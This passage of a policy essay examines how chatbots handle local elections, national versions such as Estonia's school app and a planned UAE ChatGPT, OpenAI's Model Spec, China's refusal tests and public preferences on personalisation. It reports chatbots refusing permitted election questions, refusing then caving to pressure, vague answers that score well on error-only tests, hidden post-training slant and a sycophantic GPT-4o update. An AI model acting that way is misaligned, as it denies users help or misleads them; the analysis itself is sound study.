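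A chatbot can reasonably cite *Global Times* for the Chinese government's views. Citing it on the United States' form of government, as Claude did, or on the Uyghur genocide, as ChatGPT did, is much harder to defend. Even so, a citation doesn't show that the chatbot repeated propaganda. In NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), chatbots debunked false foreign narratives about three-quarters of the time.

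### Asking a chatbot how to vote

Some people want voting advice from chatbots as well as facts such as deadlines. In a Dutch survey described in the University of Amsterdam's *Don't ask AI for election advice* (2025), 17 per cent of people aged 18 to 34 said they were likely to ask AI for voting advice, compared with 6 per cent of those aged 55 and over. Such advice can be inaccurate if the chatbot names a party that disagrees with the voter.

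Before the national election of October 2025, the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), compared four chatbots with two voting advice applications, Kieskompas and StemWijzer. According to *AP warns* (2025), the chatbots put either the far-right PVV or the left-wing GroenLinks-PvdA first in over 56 per cent of cases, and one chatbot did so in over 80 per cent.

Those shares alone wouldn't prove much, since two large parties may suit many voters. More damagingly, the chatbots almost never chose some smaller parties, such as the Christian democratic CDA or the farmers' party BBB, even when the user's views matched that party's exactly. The authority blames training data that nobody can check and web pages that may be wrong or out of date. The two favourites had also won the most seats at the previous election. A model that identified only whether a voter was on the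 left or the right might well name the best-known party on that side.

A dedicated questionnaire avoids this error by design, because a voter who gives the same answers as the CDA gets the CDA as her best match. But the authority used the questionnaires as its standard of comparison without testing them, so its results don't show how well the questionnaires work for voters whose views match no party exactly.

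Local elections seem to be even harder for chatbots. Beeble's company blog post *The Blind Spot in the Booth* describes a later test by the same authority for the 2026 municipal elections, in which chatbots often ignored local parties. These parties may exist in only one town, so chatbots have little text about them to learn from.

In February and March 2026, Danish researchers built fictitious voters from real candidates' answers to an election questionnaire and asked chatbots to recommend parties for these voters. The University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* reports that the chatbots recommended the Red–Green Alliance, the Moderates and Liberal Alliance far too often. Some models never put the Conservatives, Venstre or the Denmark Democrats first.

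The models' own politics don't explain this pattern. When the models filled in a questionnaire themselves, their answers placed them in the centre or on the left, yet Liberal Alliance is a free-market party of the right. A shortage of text about new parties doesn't explain it either, because the Moderates and the Denmark Democrats both first stood for parliament in 2022 and the models treated them in opposite ways. The researchers point out that most of the models were trained mainly on English text, often American, so it is unclear how much they understand about Danish politics. The researchers also gave the models no background information, and a chatbot that read the party programmes first might do better.

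The university gives no questionnaire score for the same fictitious voters. That comparison would have been useful because candidates don't always agree with their own party, so even a perfect method would sometimes match a candidate to a different party.

Many chatbots now decline to recommend a party, at least at first. Catalan News' *AI chatbots avoid recommending a party ahead of Spanish general election* (2026) reports that the chatbots tested mostly avoided doing so, although Grok and ChatGPT were the most likely to express a preference. NPR posed as three invented New York voters and asked five chatbots to recommend candidates. All five refused at first. After two or three more messages, some claiming that the voter was in a hurry, all except Gemini gave lists to the liberal and the conservative, but none gave one to the independent. Refusing and then giving in so easily may be worse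 than not refusing, because the voter gets a quick list from a chatbot that has just said it can't advise her.

### Wrong answers and useless ones

Suppose a woman in Pennsylvania asks a chatbot on 28 October whether she can still request a postal ballot. The chatbot should tell her that the deadline has passed but that she can still vote in person. "Yes, until 3 November" would be wrong. "Deadlines vary by state, so contact your election office" would be true, but it wouldn't help someone with a week left.

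Vague answers like the second one are common. Finn, Bell and colleagues found in *Why we should be wary of what GenAI tells us* that chatbots tend to answer American election questions at the national level. A general answer would be more useful if it linked to the right local page. But when the States United Democracy Center, an American nonprofit, checked nearly 1,000 answers, it found that chatbots directed voters to their state's official election website less than half the time.

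A chatbot can do well on a test that counts only errors by giving vague answers. Suppose two chatbots each answer 100 local questions. The first gives 80 correct answers, 10 wrong and 10 vague. The second gives 20 correct, 2 wrong and 78 vague. The second would do better on this test because it makes a fifth as many errors, even though it gives only a quarter as many correct answers. If a correct answer earns 1 point, a vague one earns 0 and a wrong one loses *L* points, the first chatbot scores 80 − 10*L* and the second 20 − 2*L*. The first then scores higher if *L* is below 7.5.

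*L* is surely lower than that for a library's opening hours. It could be higher for a voting deadline, because someone who gets a vague answer may look up the date, while someone who gets a wrong one has no reason to. Auditors should therefore report wrong and vague answers separately, so that readers can apply their own weights. De la Fuente and colleagues come close to this by sorting answers into complete, incomplete, outdated and false, and recording refusals separately.

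Some wrong answers do more harm than others. Several models gave Minnesotans an outdated rule that the witness for a postal ballot must be a registered voter in the state or a notary. Since 2024, any adult American citizen can be the witness. A voter who believed the old rule might waste time finding a witness, but her ballot would still count. The error in Pennsylvania was more harmful because the woman would have requested a ballot that she could no longer get.

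## National versions of chatbots and legal limits on answers

Most of the differences between countries described so far were probably unintended results of training. But companies also deliberately change their chatbots for particular countries, sometimes because the general version suits a country badly or because the government insists on changes.

### Ways of adapting a chatbot to a country

A company can make an Estonian or Emirati chatbot by adapting an existing model instead of training a new one. Albergotti (2026), in *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version*, reports that OpenAI does this through post-training because retraining would cost too much. The local training material might be conversations in a dialect or answers that local reviewers have approved. A person familiar with OpenAI's technique told Albergotti that subtle adjustments can get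 the model to use a dialect already present in its general training text.

Post-training can teach a model a political line. If reviewers approve only warm answers about a royal family, the model will probably also be warm when it answers questions about the family that no reviewer thought of. Waight and colleagues produced a similar effect by training an open model on state-coordinated articles. Users can't see such a change because it is in the model's numerical weights, not in any text.

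A company can adapt a chatbot to one country more quickly with a system prompt than with post-training. In a line or two, it can instruct the model to reply in Estonian, assume Estonian law applies or avoid a subject. The company can rewrite the prompt in minutes, but the model may stop following it in a long conversation or when a user is determined to get around it. Unlike a change made in post-training, the prompt is written in plain language, so the company could publish it.

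The company can also choose which pages the chatbot searches. Pointing it to official sources could have prevented some of the outdated deadlines that chatbots gave American voters. Excluding newspapers run by exiles would keep their reporting out of the answers. Users can check the pages a chatbot cites, but they can't see which pages it never considered.

A program separate from the model can filter questions before the model receives them, or filter the model's answers. In early 2025, users of the Chinese company DeepSeek's app saw it begin an answer on a forbidden subject and then replace the text with a refusal. People who ran the downloaded model on their own computers avoided the app's filter, but the model still often refused to answer or gave the Chinese government's position, because post-training had changed the model.

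| Method | What it can change | What the user can see |
|---|---|---|
| Post-training | Dialect, tone, choice of arguments, refusals | Only the finished answers |
| System prompt | Language, length, assumed country, topics to avoid | Usually nothing, unless the company publishes it |
| Choice of search sources | Recent facts, whose reporting the answer uses | The cited pages, but not the excluded ones |
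| Filter | Whether an answer appears at all | A refusal, and perhaps a reason |

### What OpenAI promises

OpenAI has set out its policy in two documents that don't quite match. In its February 2026 statement on localisation, it promises that local versions of ChatGPT won't change the substance or balance of facts. If a law requires it to omit information, it says ChatGPT will tell the user in each affected response what type of information is missing and why, without revealing it. The company also promises to identify anything it adds.

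The second document is OpenAI's public Model Spec. The October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) gives every instruction a level of authority. Root rules rank highest, and nobody can override them. OpenAI's system rules rank next, followed by developers' instructions, users' instructions and finally guidelines, which the model can drop if the context suggests it should. Localisation may not override anything above a guideline, "except as it relates to legal compliance".

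OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) places objectivity one level above a guideline. A government's wishes therefore don't justify OpenAI slanting ChatGPT's answers, but its laws may.

OpenAI doesn't repeat the legal exception beside its February promise about facts, but its promise to announce legal omissions implies that one exists. Together, the two texts allow OpenAI to remove or add information when a law requires it, as long as it tells the user. They don't settle what happens when a law dictates wording. In 2022, for example, Russia's media regulator ordered newsrooms not to call the invasion of Ukraine a war. A chatbot that obeyed a similar order could keep every date and casualty figure and still give a different impression. The Model Spec's exception seems to permit this, but the February promise about balance seems to forbid it.

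OpenAI doesn't define "legal compliance" in either passage. The term clearly covers a statute and not a minister's complaint by phone, but many government demands fall somewhere in between.

OpenAI's promises about objectivity and notices apply only to products it offers directly to consumers. In the 2025 Model Spec, the company encourages developers and the administrators of organisations' ChatGPT subscriptions to follow the same principles but doesn't require it. The promises therefore probably don't cover a version that a ministry provides to its staff or a school system provides to its pupils.

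Developers have even more freedom, because they can override the default of objectivity with an explicit instruction. OpenAI argues that requiring such an instruction keeps any change in factual stance "transparent and legible". That is true when a user asks for a one-sided essay, but a citizen reading a chatbot's answer usually can't see an instruction written by a government contractor.

The remaining limits apply to every deployment. OpenAI's red-line principles rule out using its models for persecution, mass surveillance or large-scale manipulation, or to erode participation in civic life. These would clearly exclude a chatbot that identifies dissidents for the police. It is harder to say whether a chatbot that always describes the ruler favorably counts as large-scale manipulation, and OpenAI would have to decide.

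OpenAI published a new Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says the company reorganised it around five values, including honesty and faithfulness to human intent. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), it also adds a default on following relevant social norms. That could matter for localisation, since in some countries the norm is not to criticise the head of state. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new text with the old and found them similar in philosophy and practice. OpenAI therefore seems unlikely to have reversed the legal exception, although his overall comparison doesn't show whether that clause changed.

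### Estonia's chatbot for schools

Estonia has adapted ChatGPT for teaching rather than politics. OpenAI and researchers at the University of Tartu developed the Estonian app for upper secondary pupils as part of a national programme called AI Leap. In an example from Apolitical's *AI Leap*, a case study written with some help from AI, a pupil wants an essay about Greek gods. Ordinary ChatGPT writes it, while the Estonian app first asks what the essay is for and whether the pupil is short of time.

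The developers keep testing the app against 19 criteria from Estonian educational psychologists, such as whether it prompts pupils to catch their own mistakes. The app replies only in Estonian except in language lessons, and it can direct a pupil in distress to Estonian support services. OpenAI doesn't train its models on the pupils' conversations. OpenAI's *The Future Starts in This Room* describes the product as an educational ChatGPT with prompts customised to Estonian teaching and culture, which suggests that much of the adaptation is in those prompts.

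Before the project started, ERR News' *Students may not be interested in using AI developed with state participation* reported that pupils didn't want the app and that Estonian law didn't yet allow it in lessons. Parliament changed the law in December 2025, and pupils got access in late January 2026.

By March, 7,700 of roughly 20,000 eligible pupils had activated accounts. Just under half of those used the app each week, which is fewer than one in five eligible pupils. In May, OpenAI (2026) wrote that ChatGPT Edu "reaches" over 20,000 students in Estonia. That figure is close to the number eligible, so it probably counts access rather than use. A randomised trial by the University of Tartu, Stanford University and OpenAI, with results due in 2026, should show whether the app helps pupils learn. AI Leap is expanding across general and vocational education in the 2026/27 school year, according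 to Eurydice, the European network for information on education systems.

The app behaves very differently from ordinary ChatGPT, refusing to do things that ChatGPT does readily. The change is also open, since Estonia debated it, parliament legislated for it, and pupils can compare the app with ordinary ChatGPT at home. None of the published aims involves changing what the chatbot tells pupils about Estonian politics.

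### The version for the UAE government

In February 2026, Albergotti reported in Semafor that OpenAI was working with G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company, on a version of ChatGPT for the United Arab Emirates (UAE) that would be fluent in the local Arabic dialect and might restrict some content. OpenAI officials told him that it was for the government's own use. One anonymous person who had worked on the project said the UAE hoped the chatbot would project a political line consistent with the monarchy's. Details were still under discussion, and this person's account doesn't show that OpenAI agreed.

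The general version of ChatGPT would remain available in the UAE. OpenAI planned to withhold content that Emirati law prohibits and to tell the user when it did so. Albergotti imagines a country that bans the promotion of gay rights, where a user who asks about them might get a message that the request breaks local law.

OpenAI's financial ties with Abu Dhabi make it harder to trust the company as the sole judge of its own red lines. The G42-backed investment company MGX put money into OpenAI in October 2025. G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the UAE's national security adviser and the brother of its president.

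On 2 November 2026, OpenAI and Abu Dhabi signed four agreements, according to a state news agency report in Gulf News, *Sheikh Khaled meets Sam Altman, witnesses signing of agreements with OpenAI*. One is a five-year deal with a G42 subsidiary to spread OpenAI's models through government, business and education. The report doesn't mention a chatbot with a local dialect or a political line. Essaid (2026), in *OpenAI deal to cut Abu Dhabi government processing times*, reports that the partnership began early that year. Albergotti's article appeared at about the same time, but this doesn't establish that the article and the partnership concern the same product.

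The government agreement localises more transparently. Abu Dhabi is converting some of its regulations into a form that AI systems can read, so that OpenAI's models can help officials check applications for permits and certificates. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments*, reports that a pilot for food imports is already running. Officials can trace each assessment to the rule behind it, and they make the final decision. The models run on computers in the UAE, which keeps the processing within the country but doesn't in itself change the answers.

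### China's rules

China regulates chatbots' answers in detail. Its Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Providers must uphold "core socialist values", and their chatbots may not produce content that, for example, incites subversion, harms the country's image or undermines national unity. A service that could influence public opinion needs a security assessment and must register its algorithm with the authorities. If a provider finds illegal content in its chatbot's answers, it must remove the content, correct the model (for example, by training it further) and report the matter.

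A technical document from February 2024 set tests for these principles. Companies had to write at least 500 questions that a chatbot should refuse and at least 500 that it should not. The chatbot had to refuse at least 95 per cent of the first set and no more than 5 per cent of the second. Companies also had to sample its answers to a broader set of questions, and at least 90 per cent of the sampled answers had to be acceptable.

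The set of questions that a chatbot was expected to answer had to cover subjects such as China's political system, history, image and heroes. To pass, a company's chatbot had to discuss these subjects acceptably rather than stay silent on politics.

A chatbot that passed the test could still refuse many harmless questions. Suppose that 100 of every 10,000 questions are on forbidden subjects. A chatbot that only just met both limits would refuse 95 of these and 495 of the other 9,900, so 84 per cent of its refusals would be mistakes. The real share should be lower, because most people ask about things like recipes and code, which are much less likely to trigger a refusal than the test questions. A user who gets a refusal with no reason can't tell whether it was a legal ban or an error.

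In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu (2026) asked Chinese and foreign models 145 questions about Chinese politics. The Chinese models refused more often, gave shorter answers and made more factual errors, which is consistent with these rules. The refusals are fairly direct evidence of the rules' effect, since ordinary web text is unlikely to teach a model to decline a question about a politician. A favourable tone is harder to attribute to the rules, because state media in the training text could produce it without any legal order to the company.

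### Pressure from other governments

Governments with less detailed rules usually act after an answer has caused offence. In July 2025, xAI's Grok posted vulgar insults about President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan in reply to Turkish users on X. Insulting the president is a crime in Turkey, so a court in Ankara was able to order a block on some of the posts. Blocking existing posts does not affect what Grok writes later, which only xAI could change.

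In February 2024, Google's Gemini was asked whether India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, was a fascist, and it mentioned that some experts had described his policies that way. A government minister accused Google of breaking Indian law. In March the government issued an advisory telling companies to get permission before releasing unreliable or insufficiently tested AI models to the public, but it dropped that requirement two weeks later. The advisory's legal force was uncertain, and OpenAI's phrase "legal compliance" doesn't make clear whether it covers such demands.

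Google then limited Gemini's answers about the Indian election, and Meta's chatbot directed users with some election questions to the Election Commission. The government's anger does not fully explain these limits, since Google had already announced similar ones for the American election in December 2023. Companies also have a reason to refuse all election questions, because doing so offends no party, though voters get no answer.

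The companies have also handled national differences in other ways. Google Maps has long shown Kashmir's borders as a solid line to users in India and a dashed line to users elsewhere, without telling them that the map differs. In January 2026, after an outcry over sexualised images of real people, X announced that it would block Grok from making such images where they were illegal. Meta offers downloadable models, which other organisations can adapt to a country without asking Meta about each answer.

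Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in China. Under the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Claude should always tell users what it can't help with, even if it can't explain why, so that they can look elsewhere. Businesses using the model can't remove this requirement. Anthropic promises less than OpenAI does about explaining the reason for an omission, but its promise also covers products that other businesses build on Claude.

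Some democracies also apply this kind of pressure. The United States, for example, sets political conditions for the chatbots its federal agencies buy.

### Models with state backing

A country can also support its own models instead of adapting foreign ones. South Korea's "AI for All" programme aims to give every citizen free, unlimited use of chatbots built mainly on Korean models. According to TechRadar's *‘Other governments will be watching this closely’*, the science ministry chose three groups of companies, led by SK Telecom, KT and Kakao, and expected a full launch by the end of 2026. The ministry is supplying 512 Nvidia B200 chips this year and plans to subsidise running costs from 2027.

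That is about one chip for every 100,000 South Koreans, so "unlimited" use will depend heavily on the companies' own equipment. The TechRadar article argues that governments should focus on access and drop the idea of an unlimited chatbot, which seems sensible if most people need only modest help.

A national model frees a country from a foreign company's prices and priorities, and lets its developers choose the training text. Its answers aren't necessarily neutral, however, and one Korean model favoured Korea's side in territorial disputes. State funding also gives a ministry some influence over companies that depend on the money. South Korea has reduced that risk by choosing three competing groups, though all three would rely on the same subsidy.

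Switzerland's public universities took a more open approach with Apertus, a model they released in September 2025. They published the model and its training methods, and documented the training data so that others could reproduce it. Outsiders can therefore check the training data and methods for sources of political slant, which is impossible with ChatGPT. But anyone who offers Apertus to the public can still add a hidden system prompt or filter, so a chatbot built on it isn't necessarily open.

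### The case for national versions

Most countries can't build a leading model themselves, which is the best reason for national versions. OpenAI argues that governments want a system they can shape with the company, not just a translation. Without adaptation, people in a small country must accept defaults that a foreign company chose for a mostly foreign public. Estonia's teachers, for example, know more about Estonian pupils than OpenAI's staff do. GovInsider's *Estonia exercises sovereignty in its ministry-led AI movement for schools* presents the Estonian programme as a country taking control of how its schools use AI, with half the money from the state and half from private sources.

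A restricted chatbot can also be better for users than none. If OpenAI refused to follow an Emirati law, the UAE could block ChatGPT, and users there would lose its help with medical questions and homework as well as the forbidden content.

A government's approval shows public agreement only where the public can object. Estonians can vote out ministers who put propaganda into the school app, but Emiratis can't vote out their monarchy, and a chatbot that repeated its line would make it harder for them to learn of reasons to oppose it. OpenAI's first group of partner countries for education includes the UAE, Kazakhstan and Jordan as well as Estonia. OpenAI reports that more than a million students in Jordan have used an assistant called Siraj. Nothing suggests that Siraj or the others carry political instructions, but the methods that make a chatbot a better maths tutor would work just as well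 for slanting its history lessons.

Albergotti is more optimistic. He expects governments to find AI harder to control than social media, because models are unpredictable, users can trick them into ignoring restrictions, and small open models can run on a phone. These factors help a determined dissident more than someone who uses the chatbot provided by her school and has no reason to doubt its description of last year's protests.

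### When a notice of omission is not enough

A notice works well when a law bars chatbots from discussing a whole subject. The user in Albergotti's example who asks about gay rights learns that the law has blocked the answer, and she can look for it elsewhere if that is safe. The notice may also draw attention to the law. Some governments would dislike that and could forbid the notice as well as the content.

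A notice works badly when a chatbot still gives an answer but changes its emphasis. Suppose a newspaper editor is in prison. The general version of a chatbot reports that prosecutors accuse him of tax fraud, that his colleagues and two international press organisations say the charges are political, and that he had just published an investigation into a minister. A national version could leave out the investigation. Under OpenAI's policy, the chatbot should then tell the user that the law required it to omit a certain kind of information.

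The national version could keep all of it but begin with four sentences on the tax evidence, call the press organisations "foreign groups", and mention the investigation at the end as one of many articles the editor published that year. Every statement would be true, and the company would have deleted nothing that it could disclose in a notice, but readers would be more likely to conclude that the editor is a tax cheat.

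Adapting a model through post-training makes the problem worse. When a filter removes text, the same program can add a notice. A model that learned its emphasis in post-training writes the slanted version from the start, so there is no fuller draft to compare it with. Even an omission may go unreported, because the model may never have produced the missing sentence.

Many of the differences researchers have measured are of this kind. In Chupilkin's test, for example, the language changed how strongly the models leaned towards Ukraine, but not which side they took. A notice of legal omissions would not reveal a difference like this between a national version and the general one.

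Access to the general version is a better safeguard, and OpenAI planned to keep it available in the UAE. A user could then ask both versions about the editor. But this helps only people who already suspect a difference. Where the law restricts the subject itself, the general version will also be incomplete.

A company could instead test the two versions against each other and publish the results. It might put 500 political questions to both and have raters choose which of the two answers is more favourable to the government, without knowing which version wrote it. If the versions don't differ, the raters should choose the national one about 250 times. With one independent judgement per question, the standard error is the square root of 0.25/500, or 2.2 percentage points. A result of 55 per cent or more for either version would arise by chance only about once in 40 tests, so the test would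 detect even a modest slant.

The questions would have to come from someone other than the government that ordered the national version, and outsiders would need access to that version. The Emirati chatbot most needs checking, but if it is only for government staff, neither researchers nor the public can compare it with the standard ChatGPT.

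## What people want from local and personalised answers

Companies and governments decide how chatbots adapt to users, and few researchers have asked the public what it wants. Most of the evidence on chatbots is about stated preferences (what people say they want), which can differ from revealed preferences (what people choose when they have the option).

### Asking people after they have discussed the question

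Many people have never considered whose sources a chatbot should use, but they will still pick an answer in a survey. Deliberative polling, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s, tries to avoid this. Organisers survey a representative sample and give everyone balanced briefing materials. Participants then discuss the issues in small groups, question experts who disagree, and take the survey again. The aim, as *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) explains, is to learn what the public would think if it had the time and resources to consider an issue properly.

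Meta, the owner of Facebook and WhatsApp, held such a poll on chatbots in October 2023 with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab. Chang, Ciesla and colleagues (2024), in *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*, report the views of 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, who spent a weekend discussing proposals by video. Another 1,108 people took both surveys without the discussions. This control group lets the researchers subtract changes that would have happened anyway:

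effect = (participants after − participants before) − (control after − control before)

After the discussions, Brazilian participants' average support for using past conversations without telling the user fell from 5.08 to 4.02 on a 0-to-10 scale. The control group's average rose by 0.09, so the estimated effect of the discussions was a drop of about 1.15 points.

The table shows the percentage of participants who supported each proposal after the discussions.

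| A chatbot should… | Brazil | Germany | Spain | US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use national organisations' perspectives unless they conflict with human rights or marginalise groups | 61 | 70 | 68 | 62 |
| Use national organisations' perspectives regardless of their human rights records | 44 | 30 | 34 | 39 |
| Rely mainly on globally recognised sources, such as the World Health Organization | 77 | 84 | 83 | 65 |
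| Rely mainly on the user's national organisations | 69 | 51 | 61 | 59 |
| Use the user's online activity to personalise (permission not mentioned) | 65 | 32 | 59 | 43 |
| Use the user's online activity to personalise, with permission | 83 | 58 | 80 | 71 |
| Prioritise standard answers that don't rely on user data | 61 | 57 | 57 | 65 |

Most participants wanted chatbots to use national organisations' perspectives, provided these did not conflict with human rights. Support was 61 to 70 per cent for a proposal that excluded conflicting perspectives, and 30 to 44 per cent for one that accepted them whatever the organisation's record. Before the weekend discussions, about 53 per cent of Brazilians had supported each proposal. The discussions may not have caused the later difference, however, because neither shift in Brazilian support differed significantly from the control group's.

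Mentioning permission also raised support for using online activity, by 18 percentage points in Brazil and by 26 or 27 in Germany and the United States. Between 78 and 88 per cent of participants supported using past conversations if the user knew and could delete the history, compared with 25 to 38 per cent if the user didn't know.

### What the wording leaves open

Participants rated each proposal separately, so they never had to choose between them. In Brazil, 77 per cent wanted chatbots to rely "primarily" on global sources and 69 per cent "primarily" on national ones. At least 46 per cent must therefore have supported both, although only one can come first. The figures show that people trust global sources somewhat more, but not what they want a chatbot to do when the World Health Organization and a national health ministry disagree.

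The two human rights proposals also differ in more than the limit, because the popular one excludes harmful perspectives while the unpopular one concerns an organisation's record. The popular proposal would let a chatbot use sound vaccine advice from a ministry with a terrible record. Neither proposal specifies who decides what conflicts with human rights. That would be hard to settle in the United Arab Emirates, for example, where the government might regard a ban on promoting gay rights as legitimate. All four countries in the poll are democracies, so it didn't include people who live with that problem.

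A proposal for chatbots to present the trade-offs on a topic "from the country in which they were created" won 77 per cent support in Brazil, but some respondents may have thought that "they" meant the trade-offs and not the chatbots. Read literally, the result means that Brazilians were keener on American perspectives from ChatGPT than on those of their own national organisations.

Meta paid for the forum and chose the four countries, all of which have many Meta users. Meta's *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* (2024) presents the forum as a way to add the public's views to those of experts. Stanford analysed the results and published some that Meta, whose business depends on personal data, was unlikely to welcome, so the numbers are probably sound. Meta is more likely to have influenced the choice of questions. Each proposal on past conversations said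 that using them would "offer the best user experience", and none of the 36 proposals that Chang and colleagues compared with the control group mentioned advertising. Meta has since begun using conversations with its chatbot to choose advertisements.

Chang and colleagues are too confident in saying that the results apply to each country's whole population. The polling company YouGov recruited people from its online panels, and only 9.4 per cent of those it first interviewed took part. Weighting corrected for differences in age, gender and education, but it couldn't correct for an interest in AI. About 60 per cent of participants had already used ChatGPT or something similar, when ChatGPT was less than a year old. The poll also took place before ChatGPT had a memory, so participants were judging a feature that few of them could have used.

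### Later forums in other countries

Meta and Stanford held another forum in October 2024 with 887 people in India, Turkey, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and South Africa. The forum was about AI agents, which can carry out tasks for a user as well as answer questions. According to Meta's *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI*, participants preferred agents tailored to their culture or region over standardised ones, and supported personalisation based on past conversations if users could see and control it. They also wanted agents to ask clarifying questions before answering.

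CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*, a summary from the Stanford centre that houses the lab, also reports that participants preferred actively choosing what an agent remembers to having memory on by default or being asked about it only once. In India, support for the option to select and update data settings rose by 17.9 per cent during the forum, the largest increase for any proposal, according to Serban's *Deliberating AI in India*.

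These results extend the evidence beyond Europe and the Americas, but they leave out some of the people with most to gain from localisation. The groups held their discussions in English, Hindi, Turkish or Arabic, so a Nigerian who speaks only Hausa or a South African who speaks only Zulu could not have taken part.

A third forum on generative AI, in November 2025, asked how an agent should learn about a user's culture. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* reports that the 503 participants, from India and the United States, again favoured cultural tailoring, but wanted it based on what users tell the agent rather than guessed from their location or language. Five other companies, including Microsoft and the Canadian AI developer Cohere, joined Meta as partners. Academics and civil society groups checked the briefing materials for balance, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy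 Lab's *People Shaping AI*.

The preference for being asked makes sense for customs, which a user's language and location predict poorly, but less clearly for law. The woman in Melbourne who writes in Persian may not want a chatbot to assume her views on marriage, but she might be glad if it used her location to find the right deadline for challenging a dismissal. The participants were also judging the idea of being asked questions, not answering them every day, and a chatbot that asks them has to allow for people's impatience.

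### What people want and what their chatbots do

The forums measured opinions about chatbots in general. In *Personalization in Practice*, Wang, Beeghly and colleagues compared such opinions with the answers people got from their own accounts. They ran two studies in the United States in April and May 2025, each with equal numbers of Black women, Black men, White women and White men. The equal numbers make the groups easier to compare, but the overall percentages don't represent the country.

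In the first study, 1,200 people each saw 20 of 60 everyday questions and said whether they would want the answer personalised automatically. Sixty-six per cent wanted this for a question about what to make for dinner, and 21 per cent for two programming questions. The average was 57 per cent for travel questions and 31 per cent for legal ones. The survey asked about tailoring answers to the person, such as by age, race or job, not about finding the right jurisdiction, so the legal figure doesn't mean people want answers based on the wrong country's law.

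People also disagreed about which topics chatbots should personalise. When asked to write instructions for a chatbot, 22 per cent said not to personalise work topics, while 9 per cent wanted personalisation only for work. A single default would therefore disappoint many people. A settings page where people write their own instructions wouldn't help everyone either, because some of the instructions were too vague for a chatbot to follow, such as to personalise "where a unique response is required".

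In the second study, 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users pasted 13 standard questions into their own accounts and sent back the answers. Seven questions asked for five recommendations each, such as films or cuisines. For each of these, the researchers found the five most common recommendations and the share of users, *r*, who received each one:

personalisation = 1 − (*r*₁ + *r*₂ + *r*₃ + *r*₄ + *r*₅) / 5

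The score is 0 if everyone gets the same five films, and 0.4 if each of the five most common films reaches 60 per cent of users.

Wang, Beeghly and colleagues conclude that chatbots mostly personalise more than people want, except when recommending cuisines and dating apps. The claim that chatbots personalise too much is doubtful because it compares a share of recommendations with a share of people. The personalisation score also counts random variation, so a chatbot that picked films at random, with no information about its users, would score very highly.

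The exceptions are more convincing, since randomness can only raise the score. ChatGPT suggested both Italian and Mexican food to 378 of 387 users, and Ethiopian food to four. It recommended a dating app aimed at queer people to only 14 of 77 queer users. It recommended Grindr, an app used mainly by queer men, to 60 users, only two of whom were queer men. Chatbots can therefore fail to adapt answers where people want them to, and the adaptations they do make can be poorly matched to the user.

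Answers to real accounts showed few significant differences by race or gender. The clearest was in haircut recommendations, and Gemini also recommended different credit cards and neighbourhoods to men and women. Invented user profiles of the kind used in earlier studies produced much larger differences. Audits that include a user's race in the prompt may therefore overstate the differences in ordinary use.

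Black respondents worried more than White respondents, and women more than men, about both overly generic answers and answers based on stereotypes. Yet similar shares of each group said they would switch on the personalisation features, so a company that looked only at its settings data would miss these differences.

### Partisans and neutral answers

A gap between considered and immediate preferences would matter most in politics. The political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall had 10,007 Americans compare pairs of anonymised answers from 24 models on 30 political topics. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports that Democrats and Republicans both saw nearly all the models as favouring Democratic views. On 18 of the 30 questions, people perceived nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning, according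 to Stanford's business school.

Instructing a model to be neutral reduced the perceived slant, particularly among Republicans, who also became modestly more interested in using the models. Hall's *Don't Let AI Choose Your Politics For You* reports that Democrats preferred left-leaning answers to right-leaning ones and Republicans preferred the reverse, but both groups liked neutral answers most. If that holds in daily use, a chatbot that adopts each user's politics gives people their second choice. Hall discloses consulting income from Meta.

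The wording of a question also affects whether people approve of the answer. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026), a study with 7,434 participants, people approved of fewer answers when the prompt was emotionally or politically charged than when it was neutral on the same issue. Tests that use only neutral questions may therefore overstate how easily people are satisfied.

### Do people choose what they endorse?

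Hall suspects that people want neutral answers on reflection but enjoy a chatbot that agrees with them. He points to research in which users preferred chatbots that shared their politics, even though those chatbots left them less informed. He also cites an April 2025 update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT too agreeable. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and said it would rely less on short-term feedback. If people approve of flattering answers in the moment, training on that approval produces political sycophancy, even if they would prefer neutral answers after a weekend of discussion.

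Participants in Westwood, Grimmer and Hall's experiment, however, also reacted to answers in the moment and still liked the neutral ones most, so the experiment doesn't show this conflict. The difference may instead be between judging one answer and talking to the same chatbot for months, which the experiment didn't test.

*Personalization in Practice* found that many people changed their minds about personalisation during the study. After looking at what ChatGPT had stored about them, 91 per cent of the study's ChatGPT users said they would keep using memory. By the end, after seeing personalised answers, only 26 per cent chose to keep personalisation on. For Gemini, the share fell from 92 to 27 per cent.

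Part of that fall may come from the study's design. The researchers had told everyone to switch personalisation on, so some people may have wanted their old settings back. The questions also differed, since the earlier one for ChatGPT was about memory and the later one was about personalisation as a whole. Both answers are stated preferences, because the researchers didn't check who later changed their settings.

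The same study also gave ChatGPT users a real choice about whether to share their stored memories, and offered a random half of them an extra $0.40. Among those who had any memories, 21 per cent shared them without the payment and 44 per cent with it. Wang, Beeghly and colleagues see this as the "privacy paradox", in which people say they value privacy but give it up for little in return. But $0.40 is two minutes' pay at the study's rate of $12 an hour, so it may have compensated people for the effort of uploading the file. More than half refused even when offered the payment, so the result could just as well reflect people's differing views on privacy as their inconsistency about it.

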